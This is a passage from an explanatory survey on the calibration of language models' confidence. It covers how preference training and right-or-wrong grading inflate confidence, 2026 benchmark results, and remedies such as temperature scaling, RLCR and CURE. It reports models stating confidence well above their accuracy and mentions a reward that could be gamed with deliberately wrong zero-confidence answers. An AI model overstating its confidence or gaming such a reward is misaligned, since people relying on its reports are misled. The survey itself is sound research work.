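on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper says 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2, so the model should answer the first and decline the second.

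This argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it may not explain inflated confidence scores. A right-or-wrong test doesn't score stated confidence, so the same answer gets the same mark at 60% confidence as at 95%. Stated confidence would rise only if training for such tests made the model more assertive in general. That may happen, since Tülu 3's token probabilities became less reliable during its final training stage, which rewarded correct answers and used no preference labels.

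An experiment could separate the two explanations by starting several training runs from one supervised model. In one run, researchers would edit the preference pairs so that hedged and plain versions of the same answer won equally often. If raters' dislike of hedging causes the overconfidence, this change should remove most of it. In another run, the model would learn only from right-or-wrong rewards. If grading is the cause, the model's stated confidence should rise faster than its accuracy, and adding penalties for wrong answers should reverse this. All the trained models would rate their confidence in the same fixed set of answers, so that differences in what they answer don't affect the comparison.

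Leng and colleagues' control shows that a reward model can inflate stated confidence, but it doesn't test the effect of grading. Both could raise confidence in the same assistant. The conversation format also adds to the problem, because tuned models state higher confidence in answers presented as their own.

### Current models

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers leave calibration out of their reports on recent models. But outside tests show large differences in calibration between models and between tasks.

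In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were designed to be unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than random guessing at 25% confidence (0.188). The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test.

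Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so a modern assistant doesn't have to overstate its confidence, though the test can't show which part of training made the difference. In the GPT-5 family, the lowest reasoning setting had a worse Brier score (0.141) than the standard and high settings (0.117 and 0.121), but Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration.

The calibration of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with the task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that its average stated confidence on that task was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Most of the models tested a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points. But on questions that required finding evidence, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about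 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its answers fell in the 90–100% range, so its stated confidence was little help in spotting mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

Newer models may also be better at judging how reliable their own verdicts are. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models stated confidence that matched the accuracy of their verdicts more closely than earlier models did, at least with the study's own prompts. If so, stated confidence could become more useful for weighting AI-generated preference labels.

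The largest gap between forecasts and results comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions. Removing problems that were unclear, already solved or wrongly stated left 87. The model's average forecast for these was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. In nearly three weeks of work it solved 9 (10.3%), with computer-checked proofs. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have given a better Brier score (0.25 against 0.351).

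The way the model chose the problems probably widens the gap. Someone who picks tasks because they look easy will pick many whose difficulty they have underestimated, even if their forecasts for all tasks are accurate on average. The forecasts still ranked solved problems above unsolved ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use such forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

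## Can calibration be restored without losing what tuning gained?

Remedies for miscalibration range from rescaling a finished model's probabilities, which takes less than a minute, to redesigning its training. Some only change the prompt. For example, a tuned model is less overconfident about an answer when the prompt presents that answer as the user's. But each remedy targets a particular measure of confidence, so a model with corrected token probabilities may still overstate its confidence in words.

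### Temperature scaling

A language model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This adjustment, written here in terms of logits, largely fixed the calibration of Anthropic's early assistant in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. A developer chooses $T$ by finding the value that makes the right answers most probable across a set of questions with known answers. The table shows the adjustment's effect on one four-option question.

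| Option | $T = 1$ (unchanged) | $T = 2$ | $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 64.7% | 99.4% |
| B | 6% | 16.7% | 0.4% |
| C | 3% | 11.8% | 0.1% |
| D | 1% | 6.8% | <0.1% |

Rescaling keeps the options in the same order, so if the model wrongly chooses A, a higher temperature lowers its confidence in A but never changes its answer to B. When every question has two options, rescaling also keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC stays the same.

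A single temperature also applies to every kind of question. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answers to yes–no questions about medicine and geography, and is right 70% of the time on medicine and 90% on geography. A temperature of 2.6 lowers its confidence to 70% on both, which is correct for medicine but makes the model underconfident about geography.

Jin, Wang and colleagues measured this problem in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026). They fitted one temperature on exam questions like those in the test and another on Alpaca, the set of general instructions. The table gives each temperature and the resulting ECE on the exam questions.

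| Model | ECE without scaling | Temperature from exam questions | Temperature from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 2.18 (ECE 0.022) | 0.53 (ECE 0.251) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 1.42 (ECE 0.029) | 0.85 (ECE 0.095) |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 1.98 (ECE 0.059) | 1.48 (ECE 0.061) |
| Mistral 7B, after DPO | 0.335 | 6.44 (ECE 0.056) | 2.00 (ECE 0.274) |

With the matching temperature, all four models became fairly well calibrated. The Alpaca temperature was below 1 for Tülu 3 and Vicuna, so it made these overconfident models even more confident. Alpaca is a poor source, though, because its instructions are nothing like exam questions. Temperatures transfer better between similar tests. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, a temperature fitted on three exam sets lowered ECE on a fourth set for all four models tested, although Olmo 2's ECE fell only from 0.133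 to 0.116.

### A base model as the guide

The main drawback of temperature scaling is that it needs the correct answers to questions like those the model will face. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use a base model instead of these answers. Base models tend to be calibrated, so their confidence can stand in for accuracy. The researchers give the base and tuned models the same unlabelled questions and look for the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

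Luo and colleagues fit the temperature using only the questions on which both models choose the same option, because using every question would make the tuned model underconfident. Suppose a question has two options, and the base model gives A 70% while the tuned model gives B 90%. Raising the temperature lowers the tuned model's probability for B towards 50% but never below it, so the closest match to the base model's 30% requires an infinite temperature. Including questions like this would make the fitted temperature far too high.

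On MMLU, this method cut the average ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Ordinary temperature scaling with labels did slightly worse, at 0.097, probably because it had only a small labelled set for each subject. The base model can come from a different company than the tuned model. On medical exam questions, using any of three small open base models lowered the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, and the best-calibrated base model gave the lowest ECE. The method still needs the tuned model's token probabilities, which some companies hide.

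Its central assumption is only roughly true, because agreement between two models is evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a base model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers and right on 70 of them. The tuned model might give the same answer to 80 of the questions and be right on 62 of those, or about 78%. Matching the base model's 70% confidence would then leave the tuned model slightly underconfident on those 80 questions. On the other 20, the temperature isn't constrained by the tuned model's accuracy.

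Luo and colleagues also tested the versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute released from successive training stages. On the medical questions, ECE was 0.149 after supervised tuning, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after the final reinforcement learning stage. Most of the increase after supervised tuning therefore came from DPO, whereas on Huang and colleagues' trivia questions the final stage had also worsened calibration. Rescaling brought ECE for the three versions to between 0.046 and 0.060, so a single temperature could remove most of the error that DPO had added.

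### Fine-tuning after preference training

Temperature scaling doesn't change the model's weights. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* instead trains finished models a little further on exam questions with known answers. It uses finished models because developers often don't release the earlier versions.

The experiments used Tülu 3 8B, Olmo 2 7B, a version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO, and Vicuna 7B. Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 had learned mainly from AI-made preference labels. The paper describes Vicuna as a product of RLHF, but its appendix mentions only fine-tuning on conversations that users had shared, so Vicuna's results aren't evidence about preference training.

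Each model was trained for five passes over 3,000 questions from MMLU, medical exams and elementary science. Training used a form of LoRA, which tends to do less harm than full tuning. The loss was $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the letter of the right answer. This is the same proper loss as in pretraining, applied to correct answers instead of preferences. The table gives ECE and accuracy on 2,000 new questions from the same sources.

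| Model | Before | Temperature scaling | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | ECE 0.195, accuracy 62.3% | ECE 0.113 | ECE 0.024, accuracy 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | ECE 0.142, accuracy 43.4% | ECE 0.060 | ECE 0.038, accuracy 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | ECE 0.156, accuracy 62.1% | ECE 0.067 | ECE 0.054, accuracy 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | ECE 0.201, accuracy 63.3% | ECE 0.080 | ECE 0.065, accuracy 65.1% |

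The models also kept most of what tuning had gained. On AlpacaEval, a chat test in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with GPT-4o's, the win rate went from 21.4% to 22.6% for Tülu 3, from 24.2% to 22.9% for Olmo 2 and from 26.0% to 26.8% for Mistral. Only language models judged the answers, so people might still notice a difference.

The improvement partly carried over to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the models hadn't trained on. ECE fell for all four models, from a range of 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069. Fine-tuning did clearly better than temperature scaling for Olmo 2 and Mistral but not for the other two. Olmo 2's result depended on the number of bins used to calculate ECE. With 14 bins instead of 10, its ECE was 0.057 after fine-tuning and 0.027 with temperature scaling, so temperature scaling did better. ARC-Challenge also has the same four-option format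 as the training questions, and one of the training sets covered elementary science. The study didn't test written answers or stated confidence.

Two later results from Jin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, make fine-tuning look less impressive. Their best temperature gave Tülu 3 an ECE of 0.022, about as good as the 0.024 from fine-tuning, although the two sets of test questions weren't identical. When they ran a version of the fine-tuning method, all four models had an ECE of about 0.24 on questions like those in training. They used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, 20 times higher than the earlier paper's, and added a calibration term to the loss. The higher rate is a likely cause of the high ECE, since too much training on a small set of examples can make a model overconfident.

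### When calibration costs accuracy

The researchers behind the fine-tuning method also tried to work out when a model has to give up accuracy to become calibrated. They imagine the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero and call its accuracy the threshold, written here as $a^*$. A model whose accuracy $a$ is below $a^*$ is in the "calibratable regime", where it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above $a^*$ is the "non-calibratable regime", where some error has to remain. In both regimes, they expect a well-trained model to satisfy

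$$\mathrm{ECE} \le 2\,|a^* - a|$$

With a threshold of 60%, a model with 55% accuracy should have an ECE between 0 and 0.10. At 70% accuracy, the upper limit is 0.20 and the ECE cannot be zero.

The threshold can't apply to every possible model, because a model that assigns every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, whatever that accuracy is. The threshold must therefore describe what a particular network can reach with a particular kind of training. The researchers leave its value open, so nobody can check in advance which regime a model is in.

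They tried to move the models past the threshold by training them on the text of the questions as well as the answers, with an added penalty for miscalibration. To apply the penalty, the program sorts the questions into bins by confidence, measures each bin's accuracy, and trains the model's confidence towards it. Tülu 3's accuracy on the familiar sources rose to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090. But on ARC-Challenge, this version was no more accurate than the simpler method's version, so most of what it had learned was specific to the training sources.

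The penalty itself helped little. Without it, Tülu 3 had an ECE of 0.088 and an accuracy of 89.6%, so the penalty lowered accuracy by six points without improving calibration. Olmo 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. The penalty did reduce Vicuna's ECE, from 0.122 to 0.047, but it also lowered accuracy by 23 points. With the penalty alone, all four models performed close to random guessing, with an ECE near zero and about 25% accuracy.

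### Training that spreads out the probabilities

In August 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed a method called CALM, which aims for an adjustment that works across different kinds of question. It replaces the single temperature with a separate scale $\tau_i$ and shift $l_i$ for every token in the vocabulary:

$$p_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{z_i}{\tau_i} + l_i\right)$$

The scales and shifts can move probability from one option to another, which a single temperature can't do. CALM then solves two nested problems, an approach called bilevel optimisation. The inner problem is to adjust the model's weights so that the answers in the training data are probable under the current scales and shifts. The outer problem is to adjust the scales and shifts so that the model's predictions on held-out questions are as spread out as possible, as measured by entropy. An exact solution would require second derivatives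 for billions of weights, so CALM uses an approximation that needs only first derivatives.

The outer problem needs no labels, but it doesn't measure calibration. Extra entropy improves an overconfident model's calibration up to a point, then makes the model underconfident. How far the model moves depends on the learning rates. For each model, Jin and colleagues chose the rates that gave the lowest ECE while keeping at least 80% of the original accuracy. Using CALM therefore requires questions with known answers.

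The results after training on Alpaca and testing on exam questions were mixed.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy after CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

Mistral's calibration improved the most, but its accuracy fell by eight points. Its ECE also varied widely, averaging 0.149 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.121, so the 0.082 in the table came from a lucky run. Tülu 3 varied almost as much, and its average score on five general benchmarks fell by 5.8 points. When labelled exam questions were available, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CALM for every model and took less than a minute, compared with about two hours for CALM.

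CALM also made sampling agreement a slightly better measure of confidence. When the models were trained on one set of short factual questions and tested on another, their average ECE was 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the original models. The test used only 300 questions, and Olmo 2 didn't improve.

### Rewarding honest confidence

None of these methods teaches a model to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, considers how uncertain the answer is and states a confidence $q$. Its reward is

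$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. The table shows the rewards when the answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

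Honest confidence earns the most. In general, if the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

which is highest when $q = p$. The best average reward is then $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. PPO-C's reward, by contrast, always favours one extreme or the other.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term in the combined reward with a logarithmic score would bring this problem back, because an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of $0.5 + \ln 0.5 = -0.19$, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works with any proper score with a limited range,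 such as the Brier score.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a base model, with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They also trained a version with only the correctness reward. The table gives the results for stated confidence on HotpotQA, followed by averages over six other question sets.

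| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. AUROC also rose, so the model's confidence scores were better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, not just lower overall. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE of 0.21 was much better than before but still large. The model trained for correctness alone stated almost complete confidence in every answer.

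The base model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated from the start, even though base models' probabilities tend to be calibrated. RLCR therefore taught the model a new skill rather than restoring a lost one. The experiment used no preference labels or preference-trained model, so it doesn't show whether RLCR would restore an ordinary assistant's calibration.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the reward or the written reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration. When the RLCR model skipped this reasoning, its average response fell from 249 tokens to 113, and its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore accounted for most of the improvement in calibration.

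On mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 and the correctness reward 0.26, with almost equal accuracy. Adding a short round of supervised tuning on examples of uncertainty analysis lowered RLCR's ECE to 0.08. But accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%, possibly because the model had lost some of what it had learned.

### Confidence in each claim

A single confidence score isn't much use for a long answer, because some statements may be certain and others guesses. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to list the claims it intends to make, with a confidence for each. In an example biography, the model assigns a confidence of 0.3 to a date it can't confirm. A program can then remove the doubtful claims before the model writes its final answer.

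Their method, CURE, starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant, and has three stages:

- Supervised tuning and a first round of reinforcement learning teach the model to produce relevant, checkable claims in the right format.
- DPO trains its confidence. An automated checker compares each claim with retrieved evidence, and a larger language model rewrites the confidences to match the verdicts. The corrected version becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one, with the claims themselves unchanged.
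- GRPO trains its accuracy. Each true claim earns 0.4 and each false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth including only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. The updates skip the tokens that express confidence.

Liu and Wang separated confidence from accuracy because combining them in one reward, with a Brier term for each claim, had left about 95% of the model's stated confidences above 0.9. They give two reasons for this. First, most claims become true as training progresses, so high confidence is usually rewarded. Second, GRPO compares whole answers that contain different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflect which answer has more true claims, not which has better confidences. The table compares the two approaches on FactBench, a test of long factual answers.

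| Training | Claims that are true | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Combined reward, best version | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| CURE, all three stages | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

CURE is clearly better than the combined reward only on AUROC. Its ECE is slightly lower, but its Brier score is worse. The combined reward also differs from RLCR's. It gives each claim $z + 1 - (q - z)^2 - 0.6$, so a false claim with zero confidence gets 0.4, whereas a wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0 under RLCR. The criticism therefore gives good reason to doubt that Brier rewards work for long answers, but it doesn't contradict RLCR's results on short ones, where each answer has a single confidence and many answers are wrong.

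The gains also varied by subject. In biographies, the share of true claims rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189, and AUROC fell slightly. However, the calibration comparison mixes two measures of confidence, token probabilities for the original model and stated numbers for CURE.

CURE's second stage shows that DPO can also teach a model to tell true claims from false ones when the pairs reward accurate confidence. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) has a different purpose, and uses "calibrated" to describe the scale of the reward that DPO implies. Ordinary DPO, like IPO, can let both answers in a pair become less probable. Cal-DPO adds a penalty that pulls $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ towards $1/(2\beta)$ for the preferred answer and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the rejected one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the preferred answer is 148 times its starting probability,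 whether or not the answer is true.

### What each method needs

The main methods differ in the reading of confidence they improve and in the labels they use.

| Method | Reading it improves | Labels it needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Token probability | Correct answers to similar questions | One number |
| Base model as guide (Luo and colleagues) | Token probability, including P(True) | None, but it needs a calibrated base model | One number |
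| Fine-tuning after preference training (*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*) | Token probability of option letters | Correct answers to 3,000 questions | Model weights |
| CALM (Jin and colleagues) | Token probability and, slightly, sampling agreement | Example answers for training, correct answers for choosing settings | Model weights, with a scale and shift for each token |
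| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | Stated confidence | Correct answers to 15,000–20,000 questions | The reinforcement learning reward |
| CURE (Liu and Wang) | Stated confidence in each claim | Automated fact-checks | Several stages of training |

None of these methods uses preferences from people or judge models, whereas PPO-M and PPO-C work from preferences alone. Correct answers give a model direct evidence about when to be confident, but they exist only for questions that can be checked. For advice or matters of taste, a developer still has to rely on preferences. If developers have token probabilities and labelled questions similar to those the model will face, they have little reason to start with anything more elaborate than temperature scaling. If users see only the model's words, developers need to train its stated confidence separately.
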